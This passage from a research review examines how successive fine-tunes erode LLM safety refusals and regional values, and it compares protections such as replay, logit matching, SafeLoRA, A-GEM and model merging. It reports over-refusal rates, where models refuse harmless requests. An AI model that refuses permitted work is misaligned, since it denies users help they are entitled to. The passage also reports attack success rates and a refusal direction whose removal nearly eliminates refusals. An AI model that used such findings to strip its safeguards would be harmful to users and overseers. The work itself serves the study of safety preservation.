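The earlier approximation for the effect of one update on the safety loss L extends to two. Let d₁ be the change that one fine-tune makes to the weights θ, and d₂ the change that the next one makes. As before, g is the slope of the safety loss at the starting point and H is the table of its second derivatives. Putting d₁ + d₂ in place of the single update and multiplying out gives

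L(θ + d₁ + d₂) − L(θ) ≈ (g·d₁ + ½ d₁ᵀHd₁) + (g·d₂ + ½ d₂ᵀHd₂) + d₁ᵀHd₂.

Each bracket gives the change in safety loss that one fine-tune would cause alone. The last term, d₁ᵀHd₂, is the cross term, which gives the extra change from combining them. It is positive when the two updates push the same way along a direction where the loss curves steeply, and negative when they push opposite ways.

In the earlier two-weight model, with g = (0, 0) and H = [200 0; 0 2], a first update of (0.1, 0) raises the safety loss by 1.0 and leaves the refusal with a probability of about 35%. If the next fine-tune repeats this update, it adds another 1.0 plus a cross term of 0.1 × 200 × 0.1 = 2.0. The total increase is then 4.0, and the refusal's probability drops below 2%.

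Suppose the next fine-tune changes the weights by (−0.05, 0.1) instead. By itself this would raise the loss by 0.26. But the cross term is 0.1 × 200 × (−0.05) = −1.0, so the two updates together raise it by only 0.26, and the probability of a refusal returns to about 73%. A task that is mildly harmful on its own can therefore undo most of the earlier damage, and this may be what happened when the code task came last.

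Nothing in the formula depends on which fine-tune came first. The cross term is the same either way, and so is θ + d₁ + d₂. If a developer worked out both updates from the original model and then added them up, order couldn't matter at all. It matters in stacking because the optimiser calculates d₂ from where the first fine-tune ended. For a single small step of size η on the second task,

d₂ ≈ −η(g₂ + H₂d₁),

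where g₂ and H₂ are the slope and second derivatives of that task's own loss at θ. The part H₂d₁ exists only because another fine-tune came first. Swapping the tasks produces a different correction, so the model ends up somewhere else. For instance, a model that has learned from code to answer without any preamble has less of this to learn from science questions, and the science round will change other weights instead.

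*Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) derives the general version, in which each new update adds its own effect plus a cross term with the sum of all earlier updates. Five rounds involve ten pairs of updates that can interact, and a team that tests each fine-tune separately on the original model will miss all ten interactions. The approximation shows how a later task can deepen or undo earlier damage, but it still holds only for small updates, so developers can't use it to pick a safe order without measuring the results.

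### One set of preferences after another

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, came closer to training one value after another. They used DPO with LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one kind of preference and then another, in both orders. They then tested the model on held-out pairs of ready-made answers. The score is the share of pairs for which the trained model favored the better answer more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means no change overall.

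The table shows results for three of their four data sets. Each row follows the preference that came first.

| Data set | Trained first | Trained second | First preference, after round 1 | First preference, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
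| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Harmlessness survived training on helpfulness in one data set but declined in the other, although both use the same names for these preferences. Bhandari and colleagues think this is because the PKU pairs gave a much stronger training signal for harmlessness to begin with. Honesty and following instructions reinforced each other. So two regional data sets labelled "respect for elders" could have quite different effects in a sequence of fine-tunes, and a team can't tell from the labels whether a later round will erase an earlier one.

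An average score can also hide losses on individual requests. In the PKU run that trained harmlessness first, the average harmlessness score rose slightly after the helpfulness round, but only 71.8% of individual pairs improved. A safety team would want to know which requests were in the other 28.2%.

The updates from the two rounds were almost exactly at right angles in every run, which Bhandari and colleagues take as evidence that the preferences weren't directly opposed. But updates at right angles can still interact. In the two-weight model, the updates (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) are at right angles, yet their cross term is 1.98 because the loss curves much more steeply along one weight than the other. The experiment also has a more basic limit, which is that a model can prefer the safe answer in a ready-made pair and still write something harmful when a user asks.

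### Safety training before or after the task

If the latest round has so much influence, a developer could put safety training last. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders for nine pairs of safety and ordinary tasks. The ordinary tasks were science and common-sense questions. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements about social groups, answering questions designed to expose bias, and replying gracefully to someone who objects to an offensive remark.

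In all nine combinations, the safety skill lost more from being trained first than the ordinary skill did. On average, the safety skill lost 17.9 points when training on an ordinary task followed, while the ordinary skill lost 3.8 points when safety training followed. In the worst case, accuracy on the bias questions fell from 98.0% to 51.2% after training on common-sense questions.

Ung and colleagues link this to the curvature in the formulas above. For two of the three safety tasks, the loss curved more steeply around the trained weights than for the ordinary tasks. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though across only six tasks.

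None of the safety tasks involved refusing anything, so the results support putting safety last only by analogy. Ung and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama-2 because a chat model's refusals would have interfered with the measurements. Their results also show that forgetting was uneven, which a refusal test would miss. After each of the three ordinary tasks, the models lost more of their ability to recognise toxic statements about Muslims than about any of the other 12 groups. In a regional model, the group that loses most could be a local minority, and an average score would not show it.

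A short third round of training, as a refresher on 5% of the original safety data (little more than 100 examples for most tasks), nearly restored the lost accuracy. This fits a finding that *Continual Learning in Transition* calls "spurious forgetting", in which a model stops using knowledge it still has.

Making safety the last fine-tune has drawbacks for a regional model. In both of Bhandari's harmlessness data sets, the model's earlier gains in helpfulness shrank by about ten points when harmlessness came last. A final round of another country's safety data could similarly teach a model to refuse requests that the regional policy allows. The team would also have to repeat the safety round after every later fine-tune.

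### Replaying refusals or matching the original model

Developers can instead protect refusals during each round through replay, which means mixing examples of earlier desired behaviour into later training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to each task's 5,000. Of the added examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer.

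They compared replay with matching, which uses the same requests but a different target. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. Matching stores the original model's scores and penalises the new model for departing from them. The full loss is

loss = task loss + β × replay loss + α × matching loss,

where the replay loss is the usual penalty for giving the supplied answer a low probability, and the matching loss is the mean squared difference between the two models' scores. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions: no protection, replay, matching, or both.

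The table gives averages over three of the six orders. The over-refusal rates come from OR-Bench's hard set. Some requests in that set should be refused, so changes in the rate are more informative than the rate itself.

| Version | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks, no protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
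| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay made Mistral refuse almost every harmful request and two thirds of the harmless ones. Llama already refused most of the hard set, so replay's effect on over-refusal is clearer on XSTest, another collection of harmless requests. Replay raised Llama's over-refusal there from 4.8% to 24.9%, while with matching it was 4.5%.

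Matching preserves the original model's faults because it uses that model's outputs as the target. If the original gives a refusal a probability of 60%, replay keeps pushing the figure towards 100%, but matching penalises any move away from 60%, including an improvement. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had picked harmful requests that the original models refused, so the stored examples were sound, but they didn't train Mistral to refuse the many other harmful requests it had always answered. With matching, Llama also kept refusing harmless requests, a fault that unprotected training had largely removed.

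The choice of examples may explain some of replay's over-refusal. The harmful requests in the mix were direct, while the harmless ones imitated jailbreaks. A model could fit both by refusing any short, sensitive request, and over-refusal tests contain many of those. With replay and matching together on Mistral, an equal split of harmful and harmless examples lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested but raised ASR by 1 to 6 points. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, like Neuwinger's, might work better. Adding more refusals probably won't help, since *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples led models to reject harmless queries.

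With both methods, the order of tasks also had little effect on final ASR, which stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama across all six orders. A regional team that can't control how other organisations later change its model will get this benefit only if those organisations use the protection too.

A team that tracked only task scores would again have missed the over-refusal, because Mistral's average code score was about 53 or 54 with or without protection.

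The wording of the refusals may matter too. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models learn a stock refusal as they would any fixed sentence, quickly and without tying it to the request. In one experiment on Mistral-7B, later training on harmless data raised the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 86.5% when the model had been trained on stock refusals, and from 10.5% to 70.1% when it had been trained on answers explaining what was wrong with each request. These explanations evidently help, but the model still needs other protection.

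### Which model to match

Matching worked far better in *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), which tested it after a single task. The researchers first did their own safety training on a pretrained Llama-2-7B, using 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests. Further training without protection then raised the ASR to 66.0% for maths problems and 46.4% for code. With matching, both figures were 0.5%, probably because the model being matched had just learned to refuse nearly everything harmful and so had few safety faults to preserve.

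In a harsher test, where a tenth of the maths data was harmful, matching kept the attack success rate at 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with only 50. The model trained with matching also refused 14.4% of harmless requests, against 1.3% for the unprotected model. Alssum and colleagues give no over-refusal rate from before the maths training, so it is unclear whether matching caused these refusals or preserved ones the model already made.

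Regional teams therefore need to choose the reference model carefully. After two unprotected rounds, Llama's ASR in the six-order experiment averaged about 30%. An organisation that received that model and matched its scores would preserve that ASR. It would do better to match the first safety-trained model in the chain, if it can get it. Matching scores also requires both models to have the same token vocabulary, and developers sometimes add tokens when they adapt a model to a new language.

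Arditi and colleagues found that in many models a single direction in the internal activity controls refusals, and that removing it nearly eliminates them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked this direction through every round and found that how well training preserved it did not predict safety. In Mistral, unprotected training and replay rotated it by almost the same amount (cosine similarities to the original of 0.737 and 0.718), but ended with ASRs of 69.6% and 1.0%. In Llama, removing the direction cut refusals by 69% in the original model but by only 6% after replay, so the replay-trained model must have relied largely on something else to refuse.

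### Restricting where the weights can move

Another group of methods limits the updates themselves. SafeLoRA does this after training. It subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the safety-trained model's, matrix by matrix, to find the directions in which instruction and safety training moved the weights. If a later update overlaps too little with those directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with its projection, roughly the part of the update that lies along them. The method needs no safety examples, but it needs the weights of both models.

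When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied the projection to their unprotected models, Llama's average ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's ASR rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. Mistral's finished assistant often complied with harmful requests, so the difference between its two sets of weights may have little to do with safety. At the strictest setting, one Mistral sequence's ASR fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, which is about its original level. But no one checked whether that model could still do its tasks, and such a severe projection may have removed much of the new training along with the damage.

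Other methods intervene during training, and Alssum and colleagues tested two that correspond to different parts of the approximation. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for the safety data. The penalty amounts to ½ dᵀHd with a simplified H that treats each weight separately. A-GEM compares each training step with the slope of the loss on stored safety examples and removes any part of the step that would raise that loss.

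After the maths training, ASR was 44.8% with EWC and 0.9% with A-GEM. EWC's ASR was lower after the code training, at 8.7%, but the model's coding score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. A-GEM's advantage may come from measuring the slope again at every step. Once the weights have moved by d, the slope is about g + Hd, so new measurements also reflect the curvature that EWC tries to estimate in advance. In a sequence of fine-tunes, they would also reflect earlier updates.

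*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a method designed for sequences of fine-tunes. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in each adapter that refusals are most sensitive to, about eight per layer, and removes most of each update's movement along them. If an update avoids every steep direction, Hd₂ is close to zero, and so is the cross term with any earlier update. The method recalculates the directions after each task. It also tests the model on 200 harmful requests and runs a short replay session if the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%.

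Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medicine, law and code in turn. The table shows a composite safety score out of 100 (higher is safer) for this sequence and two further tasks.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data in each task | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
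| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Projection, which restricts the updates, on its own raised the score after three tasks from about 44 to 82.4. The remaining parts added less than three points. Task performance was only 1.3 points lower than without protection.

These figures need caution because the score averages the refusal rate with measures of truthfulness and social bias. For the unprotected model to fall from 91.4 to 24.9, the average of those two measures must have dropped from at least 87 to at most 37, whatever happened to refusals. That is a surprisingly large loss for harmless training, far more than a Gemma model lost on TruthfulQA after training on healthcare or finance. The unprotected runs may therefore exaggerate the damage SafeAnchor has to prevent. The score also includes no test of over-refusal, so it could miss some of replay's drawbacks if SafeAnchor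 shares them.

The composite may also explain why order hardly mattered here, since averaging three measures can smooth out large swings in one of them. The unprotected model finished between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders of medicine, law and code, whereas Llama-3's ASR varied by more than 30 points in the experiment with German and science. The tasks and models differed too, so neither result shows how much order would matter for a series of regional fine-tunes.

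A team's position in the chain limits which of these methods it can use. OpenAI has every earlier version of its own models, so it can match, project or replay. A ministry that adapts the third model in a chain may have only the latest weights, which rules out SafeLoRA and makes matching risky. Replay needs only a few hundred examples, which public collections supply in English. The ministry would first have to remove any refusals that contradict its own policy, and then test for over-refusal with harmless questions that its citizens ask.

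## Whether one region's values disturb another's

Replay suits refusals because almost every country wants a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. But values differ between countries, so a team can't always keep one region's answers while it teaches another's. Interference occurs when fine-tuning for one region changes how well the model reflects another region's values. It can come from direct conflict, where two regions want different answers to the same prompt, or from spillover, where the regions' answers are compatible but training on one shifts the other.

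### Direct conflict: one prompt, two right answers

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents 9,261 everyday situations built from descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must say what the host should do. In Indonesia, the host should put it aside to open later. Suppose hosts in a second country open presents at once, and a team trains one model on equal amounts of data from both countries without naming either in the prompts.

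Let p be the probability that the model recommends putting the present aside. The average loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the model gives each country the wrong advice half the time. With nine times as much Indonesian data, p would settle at 0.9. Indonesians would then get the right advice 90% of the time and people in the other country 10%, which still averages 50%. A larger model or a better optimiser can't improve on this, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two cases.

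Adding "This interaction takes place in Indonesia" creates a separate prompt with its own answer probabilities, so the model can be right for both countries. The location could come from the user, the system instructions or software that detects where the user is. A model could also describe both customs, which would be enough for a question about presents. But it wouldn't settle a request for instructions on growing cannabis at home if only one of the countries has legalised it, because the model must either give the instructions or withhold them.

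Language is a poor substitute for naming the country. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) labels the places discussed in CulturaX, a large web-text dataset for pretraining. Among Arabic samples with cultural content and an identifiable place, 19% concerned Egypt and 11% Saudi Arabia, and the United Arab Emirates was not in the top five. A model that used Arabic alone as its cue would mostly have learned the customs of countries other than the intended one.

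In Arif's tests, naming the country made the models' advice match local custom much more often, but many answers still didn't match. When Gemma-3-12B gave advice in its own words, 40% of its answers matched the documented custom with no country named and 63% with one. Stating the custom as well raised this to 93%. But the models also followed false statements. With the country named and the opposite custom stated, Gemma's score fell to 16%, so an error in a ministry's system instructions could cancel the benefit of naming the country. Fine-tuning on examples with false customs raised the models' scores in this test to between 85% and 93%, even for countries left out of the training.

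Training can also teach a local preference that appears where it doesn't belong. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model ranked a Western name, food or drink above a local one. For Korean, Llama-3.1-8B did so 47% of the time when the sentence mentioned Korean culture and 49% when it didn't. BiasEdit, a method for removing social bias, cut these figures to 21% and 22%, so the model favoured Korean items even in sentences without a cultural cue, such as one about someone drinking alone at home. CoCoA instead trains on each pair of items with and without a cue, and rewards the local choice only when the cue is there. Across four models and ten languages, the share of Western choices fell from 43% to 24% with a cue and stayed at about 50% without one. These results cover preferences between words, which are much simpler than values.

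### Spillover through shared weights

In another of Arif's situations, a colleague's project plan contains several errors, and the recommended response in Thailand is to point them out indirectly. Suppose a Dutch data set recommends pointing them out directly. If both data sets name their country, the answers no longer conflict, but training on the Dutch data can still make the model's answers about Thailand worse.

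Imagine that the model's preference for direct criticism is the sum of two weights, s for workplace feedback in general and r for the country:

P(direct) = σ(s + r),

where σ is the logistic function, as before. At the start s is 0, r is −2 for Thailand and r is 0 for the Netherlands, so the model recommends direct criticism 12% of the time in Thailand and 50% in the Netherlands. The team trains it on Dutch data until the Dutch figure reaches 95%, which requires a sum of 3. Since both weights affect the Dutch loss equally, the optimiser raises each by 1.5. Thailand's sum is now −0.5, and the model recommends direct criticism there 38% of the time.

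Raising only the Dutch weight, from 0 to 3, would have served both countries. The Dutch data alone didn't favour that solution, but adding Thai examples would. Replay can therefore repair spillover, but it can resolve a direct conflict only if the prompts name the region. Spillover can also be useful. If the Dutch data had recommended tact, the Thai answers would have improved without any Thai training.

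### Ten adapters, ten cultures

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, looked for interference between ten cultures, each defined by a language and one or two countries. Iraq and Jordan represented Arabic culture, for example, and Argentina and Mexico represented Spanish culture. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each culture on answers from the World Values Survey, then tested every adapter on every culture. In the tests, the model had to classify 68,607 texts, mostly social media posts and comments, as offensive, hateful and so on.

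If each adapter had learned its own culture's standards, it should have scored best on its own culture's test. Adilazuarda and colleagues summarise how close the adapters came to this with a score called C-DIST:

C-DIST = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ.

Here n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of culture j's adapter on culture i's test. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Each term divides an adapter's score on its own culture's test by the best score any adapter achieved on that test. C-DIST is 1 if every adapter achieves the best score on its own culture's test.

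They also tried adding Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of short stories about everyday etiquette. The table gives C-DIST for assistant versions of three models.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

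Llama did not show the expected pattern. With survey data alone, only the Chinese and Spanish adapters had the best scores on their own tests. According to the labels on the published scores, the Spanish adapter also had the best score on the Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Greek, Portuguese and Turkish tests. But the accompanying text says every adapter did well on the Spanish test, so the adapter and test labels may be swapped.

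Adilazuarda and colleagues think survey answers lack the context a model needs to act on a value. Knowing that a person rates family as very important doesn't settle whether a particular joke is offensive, and psychologists have long known that people's stated attitudes and behaviour differ. NormAd's stories show a norm in use, which may explain why adding them raised C-DIST in all three models. It also raised Llama's average classification score from 29.6% to 40.9%, but hardly changed Gemma's or Qwen's.

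Similarity between cultures in the survey data can't explain the difference, although the researchers first suspected it. The survey texts for most cultures overlapped when the researchers mapped them by meaning, but so did the Wikipedia and NormAd texts. A more obvious flaw is that some Wikipedia articles covered the wrong country. The Portuguese adapter combined survey answers from Brazil with an article on Portugal, and the Spanish one combined answers from Argentina and Mexico with an article on Spain.

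### Could weak adapters look like interference?

C-DIST can fall because some adapters are worse than others overall. Suppose adapter A scores 20 on its own test and 30 on B's, while adapter B scores 40 on A's test and 60 on its own. C-DIST is then (20/40 + 60/60)/2 = 0.75, almost exactly Llama's result, even though A is half as good as B on both tests and neither adapter is specialized for its own region. Conversely, ten identical adapters would tie on every test and get a perfect 1.0, despite having no cultural differences.

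A fairer way to compare two adapters is to divide the product of their home scores by the product of their away scores. In the example, this ratio is (20 × 60)/(30 × 40) = 1, which correctly indicates no specialisation. In Llama's survey-only results, the ratio is 1.02 for German and Greek, 2.69 for Chinese and Spanish, and 0.69 for Arabic and Turkish. Swapping the rows and columns would not change these ratios. Some pairs of adapters therefore specialised, while others did worse at home than their general ability would predict.

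The rise to 0.89 with NormAd is also less impressive than it looks. Only the Spanish adapter scored highest on its own test in those runs, compared with two adapters with the survey alone. The Chinese adapter fell from first place to 75% of the best score on its own test, while the other eight came closer to the best score but didn't reach it.

Better instruction-following probably explains part of the pattern. Before training, 21% of Llama's answers to the cultural tests were invalid, often because it repeated the text instead of classifying it. Survey training cut this to 11%, which can raise a score without teaching the model anything about a culture. Some of the tests also have little to do with values. More than a quarter of the Chinese test, for example, is spam detection.

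Adilazuarda and colleagues also trained a single adapter on all ten cultures together. With the assistant version of Llama, it beat each culture's own adapter on nine of the ten tests, averaging 34.6% against 28.0%. It should have done worse if the cultures badly disturbed one another, especially since the published template for the survey data names no country, so the combined adapter was probably trained on identical questions with conflicting answers. However, it also had ten cultures' worth of data, which may have taught it the format better.

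Results for the raw pretrained Llama were more mixed. Pooling nearly doubled its Arabic score, from 17.2% to 33.4%, but cut its Greek score from 36.1% to 15.1%. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) likewise found that training on several cultures doesn't always work better than training on one. Training shared weights on several cultures may well reduce performance on some of them, but a home adapter's failure to score best is weak evidence of this.

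### Naming the country doesn't always keep answers apart

A more worrying result comes from models that were told which country applied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models on survey answers from 14 countries at once. Every prompt described a person, including their country, age and education. Training brought the models' answers between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100 closer to those of real respondents.

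The differences between countries shrank at the same time. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference between answers for people from different countries, again out of 100. It fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for real respondents. The models had moved towards the most popular answer overall, or towards the middle of a scale. The training set had only 20 people from each country, which may have been too few to teach national differences.

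The human figure is too high a target for a model that always gives the most likely answer. If 60% of people in each of two countries say yes to a question and 40% say no, two people picked at random, one from each country, disagree 48% of the time. A model that gives the majority answer says yes for both countries, so its disagreement rate is 0%, even though it has missed no real difference between them. Still, a fall from 17.5 to 5.7, as in Gemma-2, means that the same model's answers now differ much less between the people it is asked to imitate. A regional team should therefore check that changing the country in a prompt still changes the answer.

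### Values that shift with unrelated text

A model's answers to survey questions can also shift after training on text unrelated to the survey. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) studied mT5, an older multilingual model that fills in gaps in text. They trained it on Wikipedia sentences, the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian, and on English news. Before and after training, they tested it in 13 languages with 237 sentences based on the World Values Survey, such as one saying that doing interesting work is either important or unimportant.

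Training on 2,000 sentences from the Bible or the Quran changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, depending on the languages. Training on news and Wikipedia changed between 7% and 35%. Some of the shifts were strange. For example, after Bible training in the four languages, the correlation between the model's Vietnamese answers and those of Vietnamese respondents fell by 0.14, while the correlation with German respondents' answers rose by 0.15, though the training included neither Vietnamese nor German text.

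The training language seems to have had little to do with these changes, though they resemble spillover. Only 14% of the changes in a given test language were unique to one training language. Mostly the same questions changed whichever language the researchers trained on, which suggests that the model had only a slight preference on those questions to begin with. mT5's answers matched real survey results poorly before and after training. Training on all four languages together preserved the real similarities and differences between cultures better than training on one, which is a point in favour of pooling.

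### When a model's values are set

If later training can easily change a model's values, the order of regional fine-tunes matters. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed pretrained Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

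Most of the change in values happened during supervised training, and it happened quickly. Training a small Llama on WildChat, a set of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised support by 15 points. Neither data set is meant to teach political views, so a team that trains a regional model on general instructions may change its values without intending to.

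Standard preference data then changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made pairs of answers with opposite stances. DPO on these pairs strongly reinforced a stance the model already leaned towards, but only partly moved the model towards a stance it opposed. A second region's supervised data could plausibly displace the first region's stances early in training, and a short round of DPO might not fully restore them. But the experiments measured how values form in models with no earlier regional fine-tuning, and did not test whether those values survive later training.

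The available data may also contain too little cultural content to keep many regions distinct. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of their pretraining samples, but in only 12% of a large instruction set, 18% of a preference set and under 1% of a reasoning set. Annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural, so only the large differences between these figures are informative. A few countries, led by India, dominated the cultural samples.

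Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a finished multilingual assistant on only the 15% of an instruction set that they had labelled as cultural. Its accuracy on NormAd rose by just 0.2 points, and its score on maths problems fell by 5.0. They had more success when they kept the whole data set and labelled each example with its place, subject, type of task and cultural content. A pretrained model trained with these labels scored 8.0 points higher on NormAd than one trained on the same data without them. The place labels may have helped the model distinguish between regions, but Sahu and colleagues didn't test the effect of those labels separately.

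### Survey answers and open conversation

Most of these studies measure values with fixed options, while people mostly use chatbots in open conversation. Arif and colleagues tested the same situations both ways. When the country was named, Gemma chose the correct option out of two 84% of the time but gave fully matching advice in its own words only 63% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on the first test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

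In a better comparison, Gemma was told the relevant value but not the country (for instance, that avoiding offence is important), and it chose the right option 94% of the time. In open answers it gave the right advice only 61% of the time, so it recognised what followed from a value far more often than it acted on it. This is a problem for survey-based tests, which mostly measure the values themselves.

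Survey answers do have some link to behaviour, though. Nie and colleagues' training on value ratings changed how models judged personal conflicts, except for conformity. A survey can therefore show that fine-tuning has changed something, but it can't reliably predict how the model will advise a worried parent. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which covers 30 European countries, also describes multiple-choice answers as an imperfect measure of values, and finds that models match the values of some social groups within a country better than others. A national average could stay the same while the model became worse at matching the values of poorer citizens.

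Results also depend on the test language. *MCEval* (2025) found that a version of Mixtral tuned on cultural data looked successful when tested in English. But when asked about each culture in languages other than English and that culture's own, the tuned model did worse than the original for every culture.

### The missing before-and-after test

No published study appears to have trained a model on one region's values, then on another's, and then tested it again on the first region's. Bhandari and colleagues used a similar method, but the preferences they trained on were for qualities such as honesty and harmlessness. *Beyond Static Models* proposes a general training objective for repeated alignment, which rewards the newest preferences and penalises departures from earlier behaviour. It mainly addresses standards that change over time, where a new rule may replace an old one. When a model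 serves two regions, both sets of values remain valid and the model has to keep both.

Such a study would need a control, because a region's score can fall for reasons unrelated to the other region. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained Gemma-3-12B on two ordinary language tasks. Its scores on cultural tests hardly changed when the training steps were small but fell when they were five times larger. A team should therefore train one copy on region A and then region B, and another on region A and then the same amount of neutral material. If S is the score for region A's values, then

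interference = S(A, then B) − S(A, then neutral).

Suppose the score is 70 after training on A, 66 after the neutral material and 58 after B. The total loss is 12 points, but 4 of them come from further training of any kind, so the interference is −8. The team should run the test both with and without region A's name in the prompts. If most of the loss disappears when the prompts name the region, the model still has A's values but needs a cue to apply them.

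## Combining safety and regional fine-tunes by merging weights

A developer who wants one model for two regions can fine-tune a separate copy of the safety-trained model for each region, then combine the copies by arithmetic on their weights. This method, called model merging, is an alternative to training one model on each region in turn. The merging step needs no further training and none of the original data, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the copies.

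Nearly all published merges combine languages or tasks, whose goals rarely contradict each other. They provide fairly good evidence about whether merging can preserve refusals, but very little about whether one merged model can reflect the conflicting values of two regions.

### Adding task vectors

Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared starting model and θᵢ the weights after the i-th fine-tune. The task vector for that fine-tune is

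τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀,

and the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢτᵢ.

In task arithmetic, each λ sets how much of one fine-tune goes into the merge. If every λ is 1, the developer adds all the fine-tunes at full strength. If there are N fine-tunes and every λ is 1/N, the result is the plain average of their weights, as Kanatas, Papaioannou and Potamianos point out in *CultureMERT* (2025).

The fine-tuned copies must come from the same starting weights. Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them would mix unrelated units. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that fine-tunes of one model avoid this problem because each unit largely keeps the role it learned in pretraining. A team therefore can't usefully average a Thai fine-tune of Llama with an Estonian fine-tune of Qwen.

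Song and Zheng also give a limit on how much averaging two models can cost. For any loss L whose curvature never exceeds K,

L(average) ≤ ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] + (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where the last term depends on the squared distance between the two sets of weights. If L is the safety loss, this is reassuring, because two safe models that are close together must have a fairly safe average. If L measures errors about region A's values, the guarantee is worth much less. Region A's model may make few such errors and region B's model many, so the average of their losses is already poor.

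### Two regions that disagree

Suppose two numbers describe a model's behaviour, one for safety and one for a value on which two regions disagree, such as deference to tradition. The safety-trained model is at (1, 0). Fine-tuning it for region A changes these numbers by (−0.4, 0.8), and fine-tuning it for region B instead changes them by (−0.4, −0.7).

| Model | Safety | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained start | 1.0 | 0 |
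| Fine-tuned for A | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuned for B | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Both vectors added | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both vectors averaged | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Adding the vectors doubles the damage to safety, while the two regions' values nearly cancel out. Averaging them preserves as much safety as either fine-tune did alone, but the values still nearly cancel. The original model is safer than the average and about equally neutral, so the team would have done better not to fine-tune at all. Changing the strength λ of both vectors equally doesn't help, because the merged model has a safety score of 1 − 0.8λ and a value score of 0.1λ. A larger λ therefore greatly reduces safety and barely raises the value score.

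Merging looks better if every prompt names the country, because one number no longer has to represent both regions' answers. With safety as the first coordinate and a separate value axis for each region, the fine-tuning vectors become (−0.4, 0.8, 0) and (−0.4, 0, −0.7). Adding both to the safety-trained model at (1, 0, 0) gives (0.2, 0.8, −0.7), which preserves both sets of values but little of the safety. Adding their average instead gives (0.6, 0.4, −0.35), which keeps more safety but only half of each region's values. It would be worth adding the full vectors and repairing the safety separately.

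Training one model on both regions' data can also produce a compromise that suits neither. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, call this "mean collapse". They prove that a model able to represent opinion only as a single bell curve fits several distinct groups best by centring the curve on their overall average. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, which can represent a split in opinion, but something similar happened in the survey fine-tunes that flattened differences between 14 countries.

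### TIES, DARE and layer swapping

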